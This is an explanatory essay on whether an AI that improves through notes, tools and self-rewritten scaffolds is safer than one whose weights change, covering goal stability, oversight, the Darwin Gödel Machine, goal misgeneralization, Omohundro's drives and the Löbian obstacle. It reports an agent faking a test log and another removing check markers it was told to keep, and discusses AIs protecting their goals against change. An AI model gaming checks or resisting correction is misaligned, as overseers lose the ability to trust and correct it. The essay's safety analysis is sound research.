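# Is an AI That Improves Through External Knowledge Safer Than One That Changes Its Own Weights?

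## Two ways an AI can become more capable

An AI system can become more capable in two ways. Training can change the numbers inside its neural network, or the system can gain something outside the network that it uses later, such as notes, a tested piece of software, a dataset, or a scientific theory. Whether the second way is less dangerous is an open question in AI safety.

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a file editor and a web browser. Suppose an agent repairs bugs in a company's software but keeps failing at those involving dates and time zones. After a few months, it has a record of several hundred attempts, some of which passed the company's tests. Its developers can use that record in two ways.

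Developers can train the model further on the repairs that worked, which changes its weights so that the new version handles time zones better without any reminder. Or they can leave the model alone and let the agent write a small library of date functions, each with its own tests, and a page of notes on which mistakes caused which failures. The next time a date bug comes up, the agent reads the notes and calls the library from these files. Either way, it fixes more bugs than before.

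Both routes exist in practice. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 108 methods by which coding agents learn from their own work. A single failed test, for example, can become a stored memory, a debugging skill, a new order of steps or training data. Only 14 of the methods mainly change the model's weights, while the other 94 mainly change what surrounds the model. As of September 2026, there was no public documentation of any commercial product in the survey making lasting updates to its model's weights from the code it works on. The companies that supply the models do train new versions on their own release schedule, so a customer may well receive both kinds of improvement.

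### Weights, context and scaffold

A neural network consists of layers of connected nodes. The strength of each connection is called a weight, and together the weights determine how the network turns an input into an output. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights in response to the model's mistakes on examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as the repairs above, and needs far less computing. Weights can also change without training. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own weights directly while it works. The term "weight change" covers initial training, fine-tuning and direct rewriting.

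A frozen model is one whose weights stay the same while people use it. It can still behave differently from one task to the next because its output depends on its context, which is the text it receives as input, including instructions, the user's request and any files it has opened. Context is limited in size and normally disappears when the task ends. Memory works around these limits by storing records of past work, which software retrieves and places in the context of a later task. Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a search engine or the date library. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that supplies the prompts, tools and memory and sets the order of steps. AISafety.info, an educational site on AI risk, notes that the term does not typically include code that alters the model's internals, so fine-tuning does not count as scaffolding.

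*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) explains how a frozen model can do more than it did before by drawing on Donald Norman's work on cognitive artifacts, the physical aids that people think with. A shopping list does not change the shopper's memory, but it replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easy one of recognising items on a page. Similarly, a map shows a traveller spatial relations that they could not otherwise see. With the agent's notes, the model only has to recognise a failure that they describe, instead of working out again why a test fails every October.

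The gain therefore depends on the files staying in place. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* treats this as a weakness. A scaffold that remembers or reflects adds overhead at every step and takes up room in the context, and its benefit disappears when someone removes it, because the model itself has learned nothing. A developer worried about safety may see the ability to remove the gain as an advantage.

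Storing what an agent has learned does not guarantee that it improves. Zhou, Hu and colleagues cite CTIM-Rover, which added memories of earlier tasks to an existing bug-fixing agent and did no better than the agent without them, probably because irrelevant memories distracted the model. Some designs filter what gets stored. *FlowEvo* (2026), which keeps its base model fixed, turns a procedure into a reusable program only if it comes from a successful attempt that passed a check. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that changes some part of itself in response to its own experience, with the aim of doing better in future. The change must have a lasting effect on how the agent acts, so an instruction that shapes only one reply does not count.

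### The four parts of an agent

A compact notation for all this comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, who adapted it from Gao and colleagues. They describe an agent as four parts that can each change:

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

| Part | What it is | A change in the bug-fixing agent | Where the change sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, the model | The neural network, with its weights | Fine-tuning on past repairs | In the weights |
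| mem, the memory | Stored records of past work | Notes on time-zone failures | External |
| T, the tools | Programs the agent can call | The tested date library | External |
| W, the workflow | The order of steps, and the division of work if there are several agents | A new step that runs the date tests before any edit | External |

The agent takes on a task and produces a trajectory, written τ (tau). This is the full sequence of situations and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on up to the final situation. It then receives feedback, r, which may come from outside, as when a test passes or fails, or from the agent's own assessment of its work. An evolution function, f, takes the current agent, the trajectory and the feedback, and returns the updated agent, θ′ (theta prime):

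θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The function can change one part or several. Fine-tuning the bug-fixer gives θ′ = (M′, mem, T, W), where only the model is new. Writing the notes and the library gives θ′ = (M, mem′, T′, W). Repeating the update after every task produces a chain of agents, each built from the last.

Shao and colleagues also define the designer's goal as choosing the f that yields the highest total utility over a series of tasks, where utility usually means performance. The formula doesn't reward the agent for staying honest or continuing to refuse harmful requests, so an update that damages those traits while raising the score counts as a success. This applies to updates to any of the four parts, including the external ones.

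The meaning of θ varies between papers. In most machine-learning papers it means only the weights. Zhou, Hu and colleagues use it this way and give the agent's other parts separate letters. Gao and colleagues use it for the model together with its context. Shao and colleagues use it for the entire agent, so in their notation θ can change even if the weights don't.

The division into model, memory, tools and workflow is still in use, for instance in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), but its three external parts cover a wide range of changes. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) separates frozen-weight agents that rewrite their own instructions or code from those that only add to a store they can consult. A misleading note affects the tasks that retrieve it, as Zhou, Hu and colleagues observe, whereas a bad rule about when to stop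 or what to check may affect every task. An agent that rewrites its own code is therefore improving externally, but the rewrite can affect nearly as much of its behavior as a change to its weights.

### Private files and public knowledge

Some external artifacts are useful only to the agent that made them. The notes on time-zone failures refer to one company's code, and the workflow runs inside one scaffold. Deleting them removes the improvement.

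Other artifacts are useful to anyone who has a copy. AISafety.info gives the example of FunSearch, a scaffold that used a language model to find new solutions to the cap set problem, a central question in combinatorics. Those solutions were significantly better than the ones people had found, and mathematicians can now use them without running any AI. Similarly, anyone with a copy can use a date library once the company publishes it.

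Zhou, Hu and colleagues would not count a theorem or a published program as an improvement of the agent. They separate the product of a task from a change to the system that does the task, so they exclude the search for better algorithms by Google's AlphaEvolve. This rule is sensible for measuring whether an agent has learned, but it is too narrow for judging risk, since a published result can later enter the context of the same agent, or of many others, and make them all more capable. It can also help people, including those who want to check what AI systems are doing. A developer can restore the old agent by deleting its private notes, but nobody can recall a published result.

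### Three questions about risk

Goal stability is how far an AI keeps the same goals after an improvement. Training on successful repairs might teach the bug-fixer about time zones but also make it prioritize passing tests over writing correct software. Adding a library of date functions seems less likely to have that side effect. But notes can work like instructions, and a frozen model that reads "always make the test pass" may act on it. Shao and colleagues report that safety declined after changes to each of the four parts, so improving through external knowledge isn't guaranteed to be safe.

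Oversight here means people's ability to understand, test, correct and undo what an AI does or becomes. An engineer can read the time-zone lesson in the AI's notes, but no one can read it off a list of several billion weights. It is much less clear how far that advantage extends to ten thousand pages of notes, or to a theory that no human understands.

The last question is how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a period called takeoff. A retrained model can be better at everything at once, including designing its successor. Files take little work to write, and other agents can copy them within seconds. Either property could make progress too fast for people to respond to, and it is not obvious which would speed it up more.

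The answers could favor different routes. Improving through external knowledge might keep an AI's goals steady and be easy to inspect, but it might also make the AI more capable faster.

### Comparing at equal capability

Suppose that the fine-tuned agent fixes 80 per cent of the bugs it meets and the agent with the notes fixes 50 per cent, but the fine-tuned agent does more harm when an attacker asks it to write malicious software. The training may have weakened its tendency to refuse, or the agent may simply be a better programmer. Bengio and colleagues note that systems able to write working code also help people to create malware, and they define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Greater skill can raise both, whether it comes from fine-tuning or from notes.

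A fair comparison therefore holds the gain in capability fixed. Start with one agent and make two copies. Change the weights of one and the external files of the other until both have improved by the same amount. If J is an agent's average score on a chosen set of tasks, under the same limits on time and computing, the condition is

J(θ after weight change) − J(θ) = J(θ after external improvement) − J(θ)

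and the thing to find out is which of the two improved agents carries more risk. The limit on computing belongs in the condition because notes and tools take up context every time the agent uses them.

Published results rarely meet this condition. Zhou, Hu and colleagues list two systems that their makers tested on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. Agent-RLVR, which changes weights, improved from 9.4 to 22.4 per cent. Live-SWE-agent, which writes its own tools as it works, improved from 70.6 to 75.4 per cent. If a safety test found Live-SWE-agent more dangerous, that would be almost no evidence about the two routes, because the agents differed so much in ability to begin with.

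*ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a better model for the experiment, although it was designed to test when an agent that has trained on its stored records can safely stop consulting them. It compares the retrained model without its records against the original model with them, on the same held-back problems. The agent can drop the records for a skill only if the retrained model's score reaches a set minimum and its score minus the original's reaches a set margin. With the margin near zero, this is close to a test of whether the same experience produces equal capability when stored in weights and in files. A researcher could take pairs that pass and measure how often each model refuses harmful requests. The match in capability would be rough, because in multi-step tasks ENGRAM's check scores single actions and leaves whole tasks to a separate evaluation. Two agents with the same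 average score on ordinary bugs might also differ sharply in their ability to break into computers, so the tasks used to measure J would have to include dangerous ones.

In the 2023 essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that "at a fixed level of capability" people are safer the more they rely on language-model agents rather than on larger models. This contrast differs slightly from the one between external improvement and weight change, because an agent's developers may also fine-tune the model inside it, but the condition of fixed capability matters for both. Someone could accept Christiano's claim in full and still oppose work on better scaffolds because they think it adds to the total capability available instead of replacing some of what larger models would have supplied. Whether it adds or replaces depends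 on how quickly each route delivers its gains, which a comparison at equal capability leaves out.

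## Cases that are hard to classify

The bug-fixing agent makes the two routes look easy to tell apart, because fine-tuning changes its weights and a page of notes doesn't. Other systems are harder to place. Some add a small set of trained numbers to a model and leave the original ones alone, and some let an agent rewrite the program that runs it. Four questions bring out the differences:

- Does the change alter the weights?
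- Can a person read it?
- Can someone remove it without damaging anything else?
- Does it affect every task, or only the tasks that retrieve it?

Ordinary fine-tuning alters the weights, leaves nothing a person can read, is hard to undo selectively and affects every task. The notes on time-zone failures leave the weights unchanged, can be read by a person, are easy to remove selectively and affect only some tasks. Many changes fit neither pattern, so knowing whether the weights changed is not enough to classify them.

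### From a notebook to a rewritten scaffold

The simplest external artifact is a notebook, a file of notes that the agent searches when it needs help. Removing it may not undo all its effects. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, points out that deleting a memory planted by an attacker does not delete the procedures, workflow rules or shared files that the agent has since derived from it.

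An adapter is a small trained add-on to a model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, training leaves a weight matrix W of the original model fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A. The model then computes with

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6 per cent as many. The original matrix is still on disk, and an engineer can restore the old model exactly by unloading the adapter. In that respect an adapter resembles a file. But the model computes with different numbers while the adapter is loaded, so this is a weight change, and B and A are no more readable than the other weights. There is also no simple way to remove one unwanted behaviour from an adapter and keep the useful skill that came with it.

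Some software puts the same stored text, such as a page of standing instructions, in the context of every task. A person can read and delete this text as easily as a notebook, but it affects as many tasks as fine-tuning does. Chen and colleagues illustrate how a sentence's effect depends on where it is stored, using a remark that a user wants the fastest option even at a higher price. The remark does little if it is on a web page the agent visits. It shapes later answers for that user if it is stored as a preference, and it can affect many tasks if it is stored as a workflow rule. In a template for tool calls, it can lead the agent to spend the user's money.

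Information can also be stored outside the weights in a form people can't read. For example, software can save a cache of the intermediate numbers a model computes when it first reads a long document, so that the model doesn't have to process the document again. Chen and colleagues group these caches with weights and adapters because people cannot inspect them as directly as a written memory.

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold produces code. People can read the code in principle, though a large machine-written scaffold may be hard to follow. The code runs in every task. Undoing a rewrite is easy if someone kept the earlier version and nothing newer depends on the change.

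| Change | Alters the weights? | Readable? | Removable without damage? | Which tasks does it affect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Yes | No | Only by restoring an older copy of the model | All |
| Adapter | Yes, while loaded | No | Yes, but only as a whole | All, while loaded |
| Notebook | No | Yes | Yes, unless the agent has built on it | Those that retrieve it |
| Memory always in the context | No | Yes | Yes, unless the agent has built on it | All |
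| Saved cache | No | No | Yes | Those that load it |
| Self-rewritten scaffold | No | Yes, as code | Yes, unless later code depends on it | All |

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrites its own scaffold. Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the newer system tests its changes instead and keeps an archive of variants, in a process similar to biological evolution.

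The system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a command line, a file editor and a frozen model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, a fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of coding tasks, 10 at first and up to 200 if it does well. It joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. Because changing the agent is itself a coding task, a better coder should also be better at improving itself. A control experiment supports this, since progress tapered off early when the original agent made all the changes.

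After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of a sample of SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0 per cent. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. On SWE-bench, the agent's changes included an editor that could replace an exact piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and a workflow that made several attempts and chose the best.

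Zhang and colleagues also tested the finished scaffold with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0 per cent of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 23.0 and 33.0 per cent. The improvement is therefore in the code, not in the model that wrote it. It also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by more than it raised the score of the model that had produced it, so an external improvement can become more effective when someone installs newer weights.

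*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account from Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, describes an agent that wrote a fake log of software tests it had never run, although its weights were frozen. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated it as evidence that its code had passed.

The researchers then set the system to fix this problem. They added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran, so that a checking program could detect when the model imitated the markers in its own text. One variant legitimately scored 1.67 out of a possible 2. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, or raising the measured score without solving the underlying problem. They had hidden the checking program from the agent because such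 hacking was more frequent when the agent could see it.

No further training took place during the run, so training cannot explain this variant. The search selected for high scores, and the variant scored well by disabling the check. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behavior in the generated agents, but they warn that such a loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations if its tests leave out properties that people care about.

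Readable code helped. Sakana AI says the archive's record of every change let the team catch the cheating quickly. But a comment in the altered code described the edit as a switch to a structured format, which looks like routine tidying, so a reviewer had to know what the markers were for to recognize the cheating.

The agent could not edit the program that picks parents and maintains the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the design by making the procedure that generates modifications editable too. A single rewrite can then affect how the system produces all its later rewrites, even though the model's weights never change.

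### SIA, which uses both routes

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) combines the two routes in one loop. A supervising model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the full record of another agent's attempts at a task, then chooses whether to rewrite that agent's scaffold or train a rank-32 LoRA adapter for its model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. An automatic grader scores the results.

Hebbar and colleagues tried this on three tasks. The LawBench task is to identify the correct charge, out of 191, from descriptions of Chinese criminal cases. The TriMul task is to write fast graphics-chip code for an operation in protein-structure prediction. The third task is to fill in missing values in measurements of gene activity in single cells.

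| Task and measure | Start | After scaffold changes | After weight changes as well | Scaffold's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench, accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 64% |
| TriMul, speed score | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1% |
| Gene activity, reconstruction score | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 80% |

The relative contributions of scaffold changes and training varied greatly between tasks. On TriMul, scaffold changes helped very little, and training then cut the running time from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds. On the gene data, most of the gain came before any training.

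These shares depend partly on the order in which the changes were made. In all three tasks, the supervising model changed the scaffold first and turned to the weights once progress stalled. Training the model first might have made some of the scaffold work unnecessary, but Hebbar and colleagues report no run that changed the weights alone. On LawBench, the training reward came from running the model's scripts on the test cases, so some of the last 20 points may reflect fitting to those cases.

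In Hebbar and colleagues' work on LawBench, the scaffold changes are hard to classify because they involved training something other than the language model. They built a conventional text classifier, a small program that learns from labelled cases which sequences of characters go with which charge. The numbers it learns are stored outside the language model. This complicates their conclusion that the scaffold shapes how the agent searches, while weight changes alter what the model knows.

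The reverse happened on the gene data. Training the weights led the model to write two extra lines of code, which round its estimates to whole numbers and remove negative ones, since a cell cannot contain a negative or fractional number of molecules. Anyone can read those lines, and an engineer could paste them into the scaffold, unload the adapter, and probably keep this particular gain. Hebbar and colleagues describe what training added as knowledge that no scaffold edit reaches, but on the gene data they observed only that their scaffold loop never produced the fix.

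Changing both the scaffold and the weights makes each change harder to undo. Hebbar and colleagues warn that the scaffold adapts to the current model while the model trains through the current scaffold, so a high score may not hold if either part changes. Unloading an adapter normally restores the old agent, but if the scaffold has since changed to suit the adapter, unloading it leaves a combination of model and scaffold that nobody has tested.

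### Is a notebook part of the mind?

Calling an agent's files "external" assumes a boundary between the agent and the files. Philosophers have argued about the same boundary in people. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagined two people on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere.

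Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto, who has the address in his notebook, also believes it before he opens the notebook. On their account, information counts as a belief because of its role in guiding action, regardless of where it is stored, and the notebook plays the role for Otto that biological memory plays for Inga. They also describe a Twin Otto whose notebook has the wrong address, so he walks to 51st Street. The twins have different beliefs even though they are physically identical from the skin inwards.

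Clark and Chalmers don't count every notebook as part of its owner's mind. Otto's qualifies because he consults it whenever it is relevant, has easy access to it and automatically trusts its contents. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it down, although they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares an AI agent's stored logs and facts to such a notebook. Whether the comparison holds depends on the software. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) notes that the way a developer connects the memory determines whether it is constantly used and automatically trusted, and that some designs let the model decide whether to look anything up. *The Library Theorem* (2026) adds that a model that ignores the store because it already "knows" an answer is working alone. By these standards, there is a stronger case for treating memory as part of the agent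 if it is always in the context than if it is a store the agent searches occasionally.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa make the main objection to the extended-mind view. They argue that it commits what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that something is part of a mind because it interacts closely with that mind. They illustrate the fallacy with a joke that asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answers that it "was coupled to the mathematician". Similarly, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it.

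Adams and Aizawa think that a theory of the mind must first identify what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition involves non-derived content, which is meaning that does not depend on social convention. The words in Otto's notebook, like a stop sign, have their meaning because people agreed on it, whereas a thought about a tree does not get its meaning by agreement. They also argue that the brain processes information by different principles from notebooks and other tools. Piredda (2017) explains in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that they accept that a mind could extend into the world and deny only that this actually happens. Piredda defends the extended mind against them, as does Clark in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*.

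If Clark and Chalmers are right, two bug-fixing agents with identical weights and different notes are like Otto and his twin. Unchanged weights would not show that the agent is the same, and editing its notes would change the agent. They even suggest that a waiter who knows a customer's favorite meals might hold part of the customer's desires. By the same reasoning, a standing instruction in a file could be one of an agent's goals.

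If Adams and Aizawa are right, the notes are a tool and the agent is the same after they change. This is only limited reassurance, because Twin Otto walks to the wrong street whether or not his notebook is part of his mind. Their condition also raises the question of whether anything inside a neural network has non-derived content. If nothing does, the model has no mind for its memory to be external to.

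Neither view determines how dangerous a set of notes is. The differences between Otto and Inga that Clark and Chalmers dismiss as shallow matter for oversight. Another person can read Otto's notebook, correct the address in it or take it away, which is harder to do with Inga's memory. But an agent's memory isn't always in one labelled place. In experiments on agents that learn from rewards, *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) found that the environment can serve as memory. Deleting an agent's official memory files might therefore leave some of what it relies on.

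### Different arguments depend on different properties

"External" can refer to several properties that often occur together but can be separated. An argument about risk usually depends on only one or two of them. For example, the worry that training might shift an AI's goals as a side effect applies only when the weights change. That worry covers an adapter, even if an engineer can easily unload the adapter, but not the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose objective hacking had another cause.

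Arguments about oversight depend on whether people can read a change and undo it. An adapter is easy to undo as a whole but impossible to read, and a saved cache is no easier to read even though it is stored outside the weights. How far a single mistake spreads is a separate question. A mistake in a memory that is always in the context spreads more like one introduced by fine-tuning than like one in a notebook that the model consults only when needed.

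The speed of progress depends partly on how easily an improvement moves from one model to another, which the four questions leave out. An adapter generally works only with the model it was trained on, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold improved two other models without retraining.

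## Why changing weights may change an AI's goals

Training that teaches an AI a new skill may also change what the AI pursues, while adding a file seems to carry no such risk. The argument has six steps:

1. An AI's goals depend on its weights.
2. Training changes the weights in whatever way raises a score. The score measures how well the AI does its tasks and does not check what the AI is aiming at.
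3. AIs with different goals can earn the same score.
4. Training can therefore change an AI's goals without anyone noticing.
5. Writing a note, a tool or a theory leaves the weights as they were.
6. External improvement therefore leaves the goals as they were.

In this section, a goal is an outcome that an AI's actions keep tending towards even when circumstances change. An AI can have a goal in this sense without feeling anything about it.

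Step 2 is too strong. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and they test whether the training worked. But those tests measure behavior, so step 3 applies to them too. A model that refuses because its goals rule out harm gets the same score as one that has only learned to recognize the wording of safety tests.

The move from step 5 to step 6 is weaker. It works only if goals depend solely on the weights, an assumption that step 1 doesn't include. A frozen model gets part of its purpose from its context, since the same weights will repair software for one user and plan a holiday for another. Only the weights' contribution stays fixed, such as which instructions the model follows and what it does when no instructions apply. New knowledge can also change how an AI pursues an unchanged goal. So the argument shows that external improvement removes one cause of goal change, but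 not that the goals stay the same.

Stable goals may also be bad. Developers use further training to correct a model that turns out to be dishonest or careless. A model that improves only through its files keeps those faults as it becomes more capable.

### Keys and chests

Step 3 has experimental support. Goal misgeneralization happens when an AI learns to pursue something that went along with the intended goal during training but differs from it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) illustrates this with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI in a virtual world of keys and locked chests. Each key opened one chest, and the AI earned a reward only for opening chests. The training world always had more chests than keys, so the AI did best by picking up every key. The researchers then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys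 were worthless. The AI still collected every key before it opened the last chest.

Suppose a training level has ten chests and four keys. An AI that values keys only as a means to open chests picks up four keys and opens four chests. An AI that values the keys themselves at least as much as opening chests does the same. Both AIs therefore get the same average score on the training tasks. Training adjusts weights in response to differences in score, so it can't favor one AI over the other. They behave differently only when keys become plentiful, which happens after training has ended.

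Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives three reasons to expect highly capable AIs to learn goals other than the intended one during training. First, many goals correlate with the intended one, so an AI probably earns its early rewards by pursuing one of the others, and later training builds on that start. Second, concrete goals are easier to plan around than abstract ones. Natural selection shaped people for reproduction, but they decide what to do in the morning by thinking about breakfast, not about how many descendants they will have. Third, an AI that pursued its reward directly might tamper with the scoring, and developers would discard it if they noticed this early on.

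The bug-fixing agent could go wrong in the same way. If the company's tests are thorough, an agent trying to write correct software and an agent trying to make the tests pass would make the same repair nearly every time. Fine-tuning on past repairs could therefore move the agent from the first goal to the second without lowering its score, and nobody would find out until it met a bug that the tests didn't cover.

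The keys experiment shows that a model can score well while having the wrong goal, but not that a small amount of extra training will replace a goal the model already has. How often training does this in practice is a question for experiments, and some have measured what happens to a model's safety after it trains on its own work.

### Why an AI might protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal-directed system that can think about its own future would try to keep its goals from changing.

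He represents goals by a utility function, U, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much the system values it. Suppose someone offers to replace U with a different function, U′. The system has to decide now, so it judges the offer by U. It accepts only if

E[U | change] ≥ E[U | no change]

where E[U | change] is the value of U that it expects if it accepts. After the change, its future self will work towards U′, and this will usually produce less of what U values than if the system had gone on working towards U. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books and whose utility function an arsonist alters so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent would be perfectly content. But the original, looking ahead, sees a future in which it destroys the things it cares about, so it has a strong reason to prevent the alteration.

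He allowed for exceptions. A system might trim its utility function if storing it took up a large share of its resources, or adopt a visible desire for revenge to deter attackers. The argument also depends on the system making plans and understanding how it works, so it has little bearing on a model that habitually refuses certain requests but has no plan to keep doing so.

The same paper lists self-improvement as another drive, because a more capable system can better achieve almost any goal. The two drives conflict if an AI can become more capable only by altering the weights that hold its goals. It would then want some assurance that its improved version will still pursue the same goals.

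### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for the strongest possible assurance, a mathematical proof. They imagined an agent with a goal, G, and a formal theory, T (a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems). The agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action achieves G. They asked whether such an agent could approve building a successor that works the same way.

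1. The agent considers building a successor with the same goal, the same theory and the same rule about proofs, but with more computing power.
2. It can't work out beforehand everything the successor will do. If it could, it would hardly need a successor. It knows only that the successor will take an action b after proving in T that "b achieves G".
3. To approve the plan, the agent has to show that the successor's actions really will achieve G. It must therefore get from "T proves that b achieves G" to "b achieves G".
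4. Since it doesn't know which actions the successor will choose, it needs this inference for all of them. For every statement φ (phi) of the form "b achieves G", it must accept that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Logicians write this as □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ".
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ.
6. So if T proved the principle for every action, it would also prove that every action achieves the goal, including actions that wreck it. A theory like that is no use for choosing between actions.

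Step 5 is surprising because "if I can prove it, it's true" seems like something any sensible reasoner should accept. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory able to express ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. It also proves that if T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means that "φ is false" contradicts T, and so T proves φ.

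The agent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. For example, standard set theory can prove that the theorems of basic arithmetic are true. But that successor could approve only a successor with an even weaker theory, so each generation could prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this obstacle, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. They left open what rule an agent should follow when it reasons with probabilities.

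This problem does not depend on changing weights. An agent that stays the same also has to trust the proofs it will produce tomorrow, so the same theorem applies to it. Present systems also do not act only on proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relies on tests. Löb's theorem does not constrain an agent that accepts good evidence in place of proof, though the agent still faces ordinary uncertainty about whether its tests measured the right thing. The theorem limits how certain an agent can be about its successor, but does not make the successor's goals likely to differ.

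### Trusting an external reasoner

Suppose that instead of building a successor, the agent writes a separate program that searches for proofs. Whether it faces the same obstacle depends on how it uses the program.

If the program replies only "yes, T proves that b achieves G" and the agent acts on the reply, the agent is again inferring φ from "T proves φ" for statements it hasn't examined. Löb's theorem applies as before, even though nothing inside the agent has changed.

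If the program provides the whole proof, the agent can check each line against the axioms and rules. It then has its own proof of φ without needing the general principle. Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one, so the program is still very useful to the agent. The obstacle also disappears when the program reasons in a weaker theory that T can prove sound, as a tool for simple arithmetic might.

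Even if the agent checks everything, it still has to trust its future proofs to prove in advance that writing the program is a good plan, because it must predict that its own later decisions will be good. But every plan to think about something later has this difficulty, including a plan to do without the program.

So the obstacle arises when an agent trusts a reasoner's conclusions without checking its work, whether the improvement is external or a change to the weights. External artifacts have an advantage because many can come with something to check, such as a derivation, source code or a set of tests. Fine-tuning doesn't come with a list of reasons to check. The advantage shrinks if the derivation is too long for the agent to check, since the agent then has to trust the program's result.

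### Salib's case against self-improvement

Salib argues, without relying on formal proofs, that an AI able to improve itself would usually choose not to, because the improved version might not share its goals. He writes about what AIs want and fear, but says readers can take this as metaphor, since the argument only requires an AI to act as if it had such attitudes.

The standard case for fearing advanced AI is that any level of ability can go with any goal, most goals give a capable system reason to protect itself and acquire resources, and alignment, or making an AI pursue the goals its builder intends, is hard. This reasoning applies whether the builder is a person or an AI. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* concludes that an agent about as intelligent as a person should not improve itself unless it can guarantee that the more powerful version will share its goals.

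Salib considers several ways an AI might try to get around the problem. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful system to collect steel for it. The new system starts dismantling the hardware its creator runs on, and the creator is too weak to stop it.

The first AI might instead give its successor a copy of its own objective function, the formula that scores it during training. But if that formula counts only the paper clips an AI makes itself, the successor's copy counts only the successor's clips. The two then compete for the same metal, and the successor is better at getting it. Salib expects exact copies of an AI to have the same problem, because training normally rewards an AI for what it does itself and so tends to produce goals that refer to that AI.

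The AI could also retrain itself on new data, so that there is only ever one AI and one objective function. Salib argues that goal misgeneralization would make this fail too. Suppose the AI was rewarded for making paper clips, which it did by bending wire, and it came to value bending. During retraining, it finds that casting clips from molten metal is more efficient, and the improved version comes to value casting. The improved version scores better because it makes more clips, but the original would regard it as a failure because it will take metal away from bending. The original can't find its liking for bending and copy it into the new version, because that liking is spread across billions of weights, which the AI can interpret no better than people can.

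This third case matters most for comparing the two routes because it is plainly a weight change. Salib's argument for it is also weaker than he suggests. His first reason for expecting misgeneralization was that training builds on the goals an AI already has. If so, a little further training might leave the AI's liking for bending intact and add casting as a means to some other end. The danger would then be greater for a successor trained from scratch than for a lightly fine-tuned one. Still, a cautious AI might refuse even a small risk of this kind if it expected the result to be permanent.

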